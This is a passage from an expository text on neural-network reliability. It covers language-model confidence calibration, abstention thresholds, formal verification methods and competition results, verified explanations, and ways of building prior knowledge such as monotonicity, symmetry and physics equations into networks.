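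The user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose makers don't reveal token probabilities, but the stated confidence is generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, and that the later training that turns them into assistants worsens their calibration. They found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

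Independent tests in 2026 give mixed results. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), both 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access (0.105). Choosing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences do not reflect self-knowledge alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and measured an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's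 error was 0.008.

A newer model did worse on research questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it judged itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model stated a probability for each and then attempted them all. Removing unclear or already solved problems left 87.

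| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine problems, but its probabilities implied it would solve about 54. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. It was much better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Part of the overconfidence may come from how the problems were selected, because a list of the problems that look most solvable tends to include those whose difficulty the model underestimated.

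Models can also be unreliable on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family.

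Two kinds of failure can produce this gap. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, which semantic entropy would reveal, or it may always fail on one variant, which semantic entropy would miss. The exam does not measure confidence, but it shows why 97% accuracy is a poor guide to whether any particular answer is correct. Visual perception caused 73% of the errors, so a user who knew only the overall figure would trust the answers about pictures too much. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models made significant progress on the exam within six months.

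### When to abstain

A confidence of 60% doesn't show whether the doubt comes from fog, an unusual vehicle or a flaw in training. Finding the cause requires other methods, such as attributing the uncertainty to particular inputs, as Bhatt and colleagues describe. But a system can use the number without an explanation, by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

The right threshold depends on how harmful errors are. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the system should answer if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. Most benchmarks for language models set c to 0, which makes the threshold 0, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, give this as one reason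 why models answer confidently when they don't know. Training a model to reason step by step can also make it less willing to abstain, according to a benchmark cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. In their own test, however, GPT-5 was better calibrated when it had more than the minimum time to reason.

A confidence threshold is useful only if wrong answers tend to fall below it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for their confidence in answers to questions whose supporting evidence was sometimes buried. In the buried condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. These had an average confidence of 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. Rejecting every answer below 90% would have removed four wrong answers and left 22.

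A good ranking is enough for choosing which problems to work on. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at least 75% likely to be solved, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 17, even though the model's estimates for them were much too high.

A self-driving car can't abstain when it is uncertain, because continuing to drive is also a decision. If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that braking is necessary exceeds 1%. The system then depends on the accuracy of very small probabilities, which are hard to check because braking would prove necessary in only about ten of 1,000 situations with a true risk of 1%. Engineers can instead design the system to switch to a simpler controller when uncertainty is high, as in the Simplex architecture,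 but an overconfident network will not trigger the switch.

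## What can be proved about a network?

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set, including untested inputs, whereas calibration and conformal coverage describe averages.

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the output should have. A verifier, the program that analyses the network's formulas, returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the output has the property for every input in the set. "Counterexample" comes with an input from the set for which the output lacks the property. "Unknown" means that the method was too coarse or ran out of time. Huang and colleagues distinguish verification from testing because verification must provide a provable guarantee, while testing can find failures but can't rule them out.

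For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same for every image whose pixel values each differ from those of a given photograph by at most ε. Even for a small colour image with 3,072 values, if each can move up or down by at most two brightness steps, the number of possible images has 2,148 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

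### A proof by hand

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the braking network gives a score of at least 1.3 to every fast car near an obstacle, with s from 0.8 to 1 and d from 0 to 0.2. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with its smallest and largest possible values:

- 2s − d lies between 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 and 2 − 0 = 2, so h1 lies between 1.4 and 2.
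- s + d − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
- y = h1 − h2 lies between 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The score is never below 1.2, but the engineer needs 1.3, so the answer is "unknown". The bound is too low because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently. It combines the smallest h1, which occurs at s = 0.8, with the largest h2, which occurs at s = 1, although no car has both speeds at once.

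Splitting the query into cases solves the problem. The first unit is on for the whole input set, so only h2 needs a split:

- If h2 is off, y = 2s − d, which is at least 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4.
- If h2 is on, y = s − 2d + 1, which is at least 0.8 − 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the score is always at least 1.4, which proves the property. The score is exactly 1.4 at s = 0.8 and d = 0.2. If the engineer had required a score of at least 1.5, this input would have been a counterexample.

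Both methods are sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic is incomplete because it sometimes returns "unknown" however long it runs. Splitting on every undecided ReLU is complete, but k undecided units can produce 2ᵏ cases, so 50 can produce more than a quadrillion.

The coarse method is often enough. For example, it answers the question from the first section of whether the car brakes at every speed of at least 0.9 when the distance is at most 0.5. In that range, h1 is at least 1.3 and h2 is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.8. This is above the braking threshold of 0.5, so the car always brakes.

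### Reluplex and the cost of certainty

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided many of these splits in *Reluplex*, a verifier based on satisfiability solving. It represents the network as a system of linear equations, plus the condition that each ReLU's output fits its input, and searches for a counterexample. It starts from values that satisfy the equations but may violate some ReLU conditions, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if it has to repair that unit repeatedly. If no values satisfy all the equations and conditions, there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

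They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five possible advisories. One of the ten properties they checked limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47, so the networks violate some of the properties.

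Katz and colleagues also proved that such queries are NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network. In 3-SAT, we have to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up the results for all the clauses and use more ReLUs to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For example, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula then has a solution exactly if some remaining input makes the sum equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method does. Anyone who knows which units are on at a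 counterexample can check it quickly with linear inequalities, so the problem is in NP.

This describes the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks, and four verifiers solved all of them.

Mixed-integer programming is another complete method. It gives each undecided ReLU a variable z that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. For h2, with u = s + d − 1, the constraints are:

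- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ u
- h2 ≤ 0.2z and h2 ≤ u + 0.2(1 − z)

Setting z = 0 forces h2 to be 0, and z = 1 forces it to equal u. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest y. It usually begins by allowing z to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy but gives only a lower bound, here 1.3. It tries z = 0 and z = 1 only where that bound isn't good enough.

### Bound propagation and branching

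The most successful verifiers obtain similar bounds with much less computation. When u lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU never rises above the straight line 0.5u + 0.1, which joins its two endpoints. Replacing h2 with this line gives

y ≥ (2s − d) − 0.5(s + d − 1) − 0.1 = 1.5s − 1.5d + 0.4

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 0.8 and d = 0.2, where it is 1.3. That is just enough to prove the engineer's property without any splitting. The bound is better than the 1.2 from interval arithmetic because the formula accounts for speed affecting both units.

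CROWN, published in 2018, carries such lines through many layers. It also needs a line below each ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. α-CROWN extends this by using gradients to find the slopes that give the best final bound. If the bound is still too weak, β-CROWN splits an undecided unit into two cases, "on" and "off", and includes that condition when it computes the bounds for each case. It discards the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. Ladner and colleagues describe the combined tool, α,β-CROWN, which runs these steps on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

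Other verifiers enclose the possible values in geometric shapes. If a shape contains every output the network can produce, and everything in the shape has the property being checked, then the network has it too, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Zonotopes, which are boxes that can be sheared and stretched, pass through weighted sums without losing precision, so only the nonlinear steps introduce error. For large networks, verifiers usually use sound but incomplete methods like this, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

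### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) took a different route in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which requires no analysis of the weights. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, run the network on each copy and return the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p > 0.5, no change to the input smaller than

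R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R is an ordinary straight-line distance.

At s = 0.8 and d = 0.3, with σ = 0.1, the braking network brakes on about 99.9% of noisy copies of the input. Since Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, the certified radius is about 0.31. The original network stops braking 0.313 away from this input, so the certified radius is nearly as large as it could usefully be. It is this large because the noise reaches almost no boundary other than the nearest one.

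The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the car would have to run the network many times for each decision. It is also statistical, because p is estimated from a sample, and the user sets the maximum chance of a false certificate. But the method works for networks of any design. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness step.

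### How much current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same queries and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. These are some of its results:

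| Task | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
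| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Photographs (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger transformer, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer queries allow every value in the picture to change by one brightness step. Attention also involves products and exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The designers had already simplified these transformers to two or three layers.

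The shares aren't typical of everyday queries either, since the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic CROWN could already verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and propagated bounds without branching. It solved 46% of all the queries, including 149 of 150 on malware detection. Branching therefore accounts for much of the winner's lead, but an engineer with an easy query may not need it.

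Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained for this purpose. One of them classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stayed correct under changes of up to two brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, a network of the same design was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Across six such classifiers, 5% of 60,000 queries were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds.

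### Explanations that come with a proof

Verifiers can also produce explanations that avoid the main weakness of saliency maps. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that saliency scores often can't show how a model would respond to a change. VeriX looks for a set of input features such that, as long as they keep their values, the output provably stays the same even if all the other features change by up to ε in any combination. It goes through the features one at a time. If the verifier proves that a feature can vary together with those already released without changing the output, VeriX releases it too. Otherwise, the feature becomes part of the explanation.

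At s = 0.8 and d = 0.3, with ε = 0.3, the braking network still brakes at every distance from 0 to 0.6 if the speed stays at 0.8. If the speed can also fall to 0.5, the score can drop to 0.3 and the car might not brake, so the explanation is "speed". If VeriX tests speed first instead, it finds that the network still brakes when the speed varies and the distance stays at 0.3, so the explanation is "distance". Both explanations are correct, so a proof doesn't make an explanation unique.

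ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, considers one dangerous wrong class, such as a 60 km/h sign when the image shows a stop sign. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then finds the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without that class overtaking the correct one. It uses a binary search instead of one query per pixel, so if the top 400 pixels are too many, it tries the top 200, and so on.

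| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: time | Traffic signs: pixels | Traffic signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 472 | 700 s | 765 | 1,536 s |
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 s | 31 | 47 s |

The time saving is real, but the list sizes cannot be compared, because VeriX lists the features that must stay fixed and ViTaX lists features that may change. In the braking example, VeriX tests distance first, finds that it may change and so reports "speed". ViTaX would rank distance first and, for the same reason, report "distance". A short list from ViTaX is easier to look at, but it also means that the network tolerates changes to only a few sensitive pixels. If the list is empty, changing even the most sensitive pixel could bring the alternative class level with the predicted one.

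For larger networks, with up to 694,000 parameters, ViTaX took about a minute per image using a solver called CP-Star. CP-Star appears to be the conformal method that Ladner and colleagues describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees, so "verified" is too strong a word for those results.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction to single features. A space explanation is any formula that guarantees a class for all inputs that satisfy it. One for the braking network is "Brake if s > 0.25 + d/2 and s > 2d − 0.5", and a list of fixed features can't express its slanted boundaries. The method starts from one input and uses a solver to prove that the network can't give it a different class. Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a more general condition that still guarantees the class.

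It needs a single solver call. For a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical inputs using 50 hidden units, this took 0.04 seconds and produced 51 inequalities on average. Removing everything unnecessary reduced one version to about four inequalities but took 17 seconds. For handwritten digits, the method usually produced 209 inequalities after about ten seconds, and one variant produced more than 67,000. Labbaf and colleagues could not shorten the digit explanations within their two-hour limit for the whole dataset. The heart attack explanations can be short enough for a doctor to read, but 209 inequalities about pixels are not understandable, even though they are faithful to the network.

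### When the requirement has no formula

An engineer can write "y is at least 1.3" in a specification, but nobody has a formula for "stop for pedestrians". Robustness to small pixel changes is a popular property to prove partly because we can require that an image keep its class under such changes without defining a pedestrian. But a proof of robustness doesn't cover fog or an unusual coat, and it can hold even when the network's answer is wrong.

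The chatbot benchmark shows how much of a requirement a verification query can leave out. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when someone asks. The designers collected examples of this question and used software to generate variations with typos, other words or new phrasing. A language model turned each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, and the designers drew the smallest box around each group of points. The verifier then checked whether a small classifier classified every point in the box as the same kind of question. A second set of queries did the same for medical questions.

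Verification tools settled all 1,080 queries, but a new phrasing of a question may fall outside every box, and a counterexample inside a box may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden units, not the language model that produced the points or the chatbot that has to answer.

Some designers describe images through a second network that generates them. In one benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers for the surroundings, and the query checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly. This defines the input set in terms engineers care about, but the proof's value depends on how realistic the generator's pictures are. Input sets based on real geometry can be tiny; one benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

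A specification can also be precise but omit something important. The braking network provably brakes for every fast car within a distance of 0.5, but it still drives into obstacles at low speed because the query didn't include slow cars.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

The proof above with straight lines reached exactly 1.3, the value it needed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding could push such a result to either side of the threshold. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the network in the car rounds after every step, in an order that depends on the software and the chip. Ladner and colleagues checked every reported counterexample with the same program. They accepted counterexamples that missed the output condition by at most 0.0001, but did not penalise a tool for claiming a proof that such a counterexample contradicted. They concede that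 no rule can settle borderline cases for all implementations. Some verifiers can account for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. It is also sensible to leave a margin, for example by proving a score of 1.31 when the car needs 1.3.

Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such errors. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than the winner. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so it might not expose false proofs. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output its proofs so that a small independent program can check them.

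### The distance to large language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change by at most 0.002. Of 50 samples, 54% passed. But the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and with a factor of 1.5 some certificates were false. A factor of 2 eliminated the false certificates in the tests and lowered the share of samples that passed to 40%. Choosing a factor because it worked in tests is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't prove that the certificates are correct.

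Steerling-8B is small by current standards, but it has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Size may not be the main obstacle, though. Changing an embedding by 0.002 disturbs the input much less than replacing a word, and we can infer little about a long answer from a guarantee about one token. There is also no known way to express a rule like "Don't help anyone build a weapon" in boxes and inequalities.

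### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose proofs as a basis for making advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they combine three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

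For a car, the world model might contain the physics of braking on wet and dry roads, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision. The guarantee can be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty. The verifier also does not always have to analyse a giant network. A powerful AI could design a small controller and a proof that it is safe, and people would deploy only the controller. This would avoid much of the scaling problem, as the Simplex architecture does with its simple monitor.

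Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, so how much it tells us about the real world depends on how accurately those symbols describe it. Engineers can model a braking car well, but nobody can predict from first principles what a new DNA sequence will do in a human body. Even with perfect equations, a prediction would require measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve formal modelling enough to help before dangerous systems arrive. Yampolskiy raised a different worry in 2017, that every verifier needs another verifier to check it.

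The last worry seems manageable, because a program that checks a finished proof can be far simpler than one that finds it. Dickson's doubt about help from AI looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for the verifier. Over two months, two researchers had the AI system Claude write the code for Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, with no penalties.

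His objection about the world model is much harder to answer. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, but the closest examples in the competition are small systems with well-understood physics. One benchmark combines networks that plan power-station output with the equations for electricity flow, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 queries. Another concerns a controller that keeps a drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 queries, but the designers had made the problem tractable by replacing the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. The proofs therefore hold for the imitation, and how far they hold for a real drone depends on how much the imitation differs from the real physics, which the proofs do not cover.

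## How can prior knowledge be built into a network?

Engineers can use a rule while they design or train a network, instead of repairing the network after a verifier finds that it breaks the rule. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, surveys methods in which a network learns both from data and from separate knowledge that engineers add explicitly. The knowledge might be a law of physics, a logical rule, the output of a simulator, or a surgeon's experience that larger tumours spread to more lymph nodes.

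### Where the knowledge enters

Von Rueden and colleagues distinguish four places where prior knowledge can be added: the training data, the set of functions the network can represent, the learning algorithm, and the finished model. Where the knowledge is added largely determines whether a constraint is hard or soft.

| Entry point | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add rotated copies of pictures, or street scenes from a simulator | Soft |
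| Architecture | Restrict the signs of some weights, or reuse the same weights at every position | Hard |
| Starting weights | Translate rules into a network's initial weights, then train it | Soft |
| Loss function | Add a penalty for breaking an equation or a logical rule | Soft |
| Output | Reject or correct any output that breaks the rule | Hard |

The survey treats starting weights as part of the architecture, but they are only a soft constraint because training can overwrite them. For the output, the survey mainly describes checks that discard a prediction or flag it as suspicious. A flag is only a warning and leaves the prediction unchanged, so an output layer that corrects the prediction goes further.

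### A score that cannot fall with speed

At a distance of 0.9, raising the speed from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the braking score from −0.2 to −0.3. The unit h1 is off at both speeds, so speed affects the score only through h2. The weight from speed into h2 is 1 and the weight from h2 to the output is −1. Their product is −1, so the score falls by as much as the speed rises.

For any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the slope of the output with respect to speed is

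∂y/∂s = Σ vⱼwⱼ, summed over the units that are on

where wⱼ is the weight from speed into unit j and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. If no product vⱼwⱼ is negative, the slope can't be negative, whichever units are on. Such a network is monotone in speed. In deeper networks, the same argument applies to the product of the weights along every path from speed to the output. Designers can keep a weight positive during training by storing it as e^θ, which is positive for every θ that gradient descent might reach.

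In the braking network, the products are 2 for h1 and −1 for h2. Replacing h2 with max(0, d − s) changes the weight from speed to −1, so the second product becomes (−1) × (−1) = 1. At least one unit is now on for every input except s = d = 0, and the slope is always 1, 2 or 3. The score therefore rises with speed everywhere. At a distance of 0.9, it now goes from −0.6 to −0.5.

The repair also changes some decisions. At s = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the score goes from 0.3 to 1.0, so the car now brakes. If all combinations of speed and distance are equally common, the car brakes in 48% of cases instead of 37.5%, and all the extra braking happens at distances above 0.5. The score now rises with speed everywhere, but it can still be too low. At s = 0.2 and d = 0, it is still 0.4, so the car still rolls into the obstacle.

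Restricting the signs of the weights also excludes some networks whose output never falls as the input rises. For example, the function 2s − max(0, s − 0.5) has a path whose weights have a negative product, but its slope is always 2 or 1.

### Building in a symmetry

Engineers often know that a change to the input should change the output in a predictable way. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A function f is equivariant if

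f(T x) = T′ f(x) for every input x

where T is the change to the input and T′ is the matching change to the output. If T′ leaves the output as it was, as with the energy, f is invariant.

Convolutional networks have this kind of symmetry for shifts. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from that pixel. It turns the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the output also moves one place, to (0, 0, 0, 1, −1). The filter needs two weights because it uses the same ones at every position, while an unrestricted layer from five pixels to five outputs needs 25.

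Averaging is another way to build in a symmetry. A steering controller should arguably turn left by as much as it would turn right for the mirror image of the same road. Given any network f, engineers can use

g(x) = (f(x) − f(mirror image of x)) / 2

If f steers 10° left for one picture and 6° right for its mirror image, g steers 8° left and 8° right. For every picture and its mirror image, g steers by exactly opposite angles, however badly f has learned the symmetry, but each decision takes two runs of the network.

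### Does symmetry still help when data are plentiful?

The case for building a symmetry into a network seems weaker when there is enough data to learn it. In the two learning problems that *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) analyses, the best solutions already respect the symmetries of the data. Training on rotated copies of the data can also teach a network about rotation without changing its design.

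*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers that predicted how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant models needed less data, but the ordinary models caught up when they trained for long enough on transformed copies of the data. With equal computing power, the equivariant models did better at every level tested.

In predicting the forces between atoms, the advantage of equivariant models grows with training compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that error falls as a power of compute, and that the exponent depends on the architecture. If the exponent were 0.2 for an ordinary model and 0.3 for an equivariant one, for example, a thousand times more compute would reduce the ordinary model's error fourfold and the equivariant model's eightfold.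 They also found that error fell faster with compute in models that represented directions in more detail.

The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a renewed tendency to relax or drop built-in symmetry, particularly in work on molecules. One reason is that equivariant models, which have the symmetry built in, take longer to develop and debug, and in industry people's time is often scarcer than computing power. The tutorial also cites findings that training on transformed copies of the data can be more accurate than building in the symmetry when data are scarce, while a built-in method improved faster as data increased. These findings contradict the usual expectation that built-in knowledge matters most for small datasets.

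The two scaling studies are good evidence that symmetry remains useful with large datasets, but both concern physical systems in which the symmetry is exact. They provide little evidence about photographs or text, where a symmetry may hold only roughly.

### Putting an equation into the loss

If engineers can't build a rule into the architecture, they can penalise the network for breaking it. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general form as

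λₗ × (error on the labels) + λᵣ × (penalty for complexity) + λₖ × (violation of the knowledge)

The last term needs no labels, because it depends only on the inputs and the network's outputs. In one of their examples, a model of a lake, water must not be denser near the surface than further down. For the braking network, a similar penalty could be max(0, y(s, d) − y(s + 0.1, d)), which is zero unless raising the speed by 0.1 lowers the score. At s = 0.3 and d = 0.9, the penalty is 0.1. Training would reduce it, but the penalty covers only the inputs in the training set, so the score may still fall with speed at other inputs.

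Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) use such a penalty to solve differential equations. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested them on equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, which describes a pattern u that moves along x at a constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

If the pattern starts as sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt), a sine wave that keeps its shape as it moves. The network receives x and t and outputs u. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

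- the average of (u(x, 0) − sin x)², which measures the error at the start
- λ times the average of (∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x)² over sampled points, which measures how far u violates the equation
- the squared difference between the two ends of the interval, where the wave must match

The network handled small values of β but failed at larger ones. The table shows its error relative to the true solution.

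| β | Ordinary training | Training that starts with a small β and raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The same network succeeded with the gradual method, so it was large enough to represent the solution but had been hard to train. A stronger penalty made the loss harder to minimise, while a weaker one led to solutions that did not satisfy the equation. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also trained networks on one short time step after another. On a second equation, which describes substances that react and spread, this reduced errors from between 51% and 96% to between 1% and 3%.

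They suspected that the optimiser was stuck in a poor local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame rounding instead. The standard optimiser stops when a step changes the weights by less than 0.0000001. Near the value 1, ordinary 32-bit numbers can't represent a change that small, so the optimiser stops too early. With 64-bit numbers, the error at β = 50 fell from 69% to 0.6%, and networks also solved three other equations on which PINNs usually fail. When Xu and colleagues continued training a stuck network in 64 bits, the loss fell slightly further and the error fell steeply. If the network had been in a true local minimum, the loss would have had to rise first, so this is strong evidence for their explanation, at least for these equations. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks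 (PINNs)* (2022) reports that equations with high-order derivatives cause another difficulty because they amplify the noise in a network's early predictions.

Either way, a small penalty doesn't show that the solution is right. The flat function u = 0 obeys the convection equation, so a network could match the sine wave at the start, go flat before the next sampled time, and receive almost no penalty. Engineers can make the starting condition a hard constraint by defining u as sin x + t × N(x, t), where N is the network. The second term is zero at t = 0, so the start is correct whatever N outputs, but u may still violate the equation later.

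### Comparisons with ordinary solvers

Even a PINN that works has to compete with numerical methods that mathematicians have refined for decades. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid mechanics. Of 76 papers that reported beating a standard method, 60 had compared against a weak one. Some compared a fast, rough network with a slow, precise solver, although the solver could also have run faster with less precision. Others chose an inefficient solver. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten comparisons with stronger solvers, which beat the networks in seven. In one of the other three, the network's speed-up shrank from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

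McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of the 76 papers because researchers already knew that standard solvers were faster, often by orders of magnitude, when the equation and starting conditions are fully known. In a separate random sample of 60 PINN papers on fluids, only seven reported how the network's efficiency compared with that of a standard solver. PINNs have had some success with inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown coefficient from measurements, but apparently have not outperformed other methods on them. A PINN's accuracy alone therefore does not show that adding the equation to the network was worthwhile.

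### Logical rules and corrected outputs

Engineers can also penalise a network for breaking a logical rule. The semantic loss adds up the probabilities of combinations of concepts, as DeepProbLog does, and takes the negative logarithm of the total:

L = −log Σ p(c), summed over all combinations c that satisfy the rule

Von Rueden and colleagues give the example of a rule that an animal is a bird if it flies and lays eggs. Suppose that for a picture of a sparrow, a network gives "flies" a probability of 0.9, "lays eggs" 0.8 and "bird" 0.6. An animal breaks the rule only if it flies and lays eggs but isn't a bird. If the three outputs are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, so the rule holds with probability 0.712 and the loss is 0.34. Raising "bird" to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.04.

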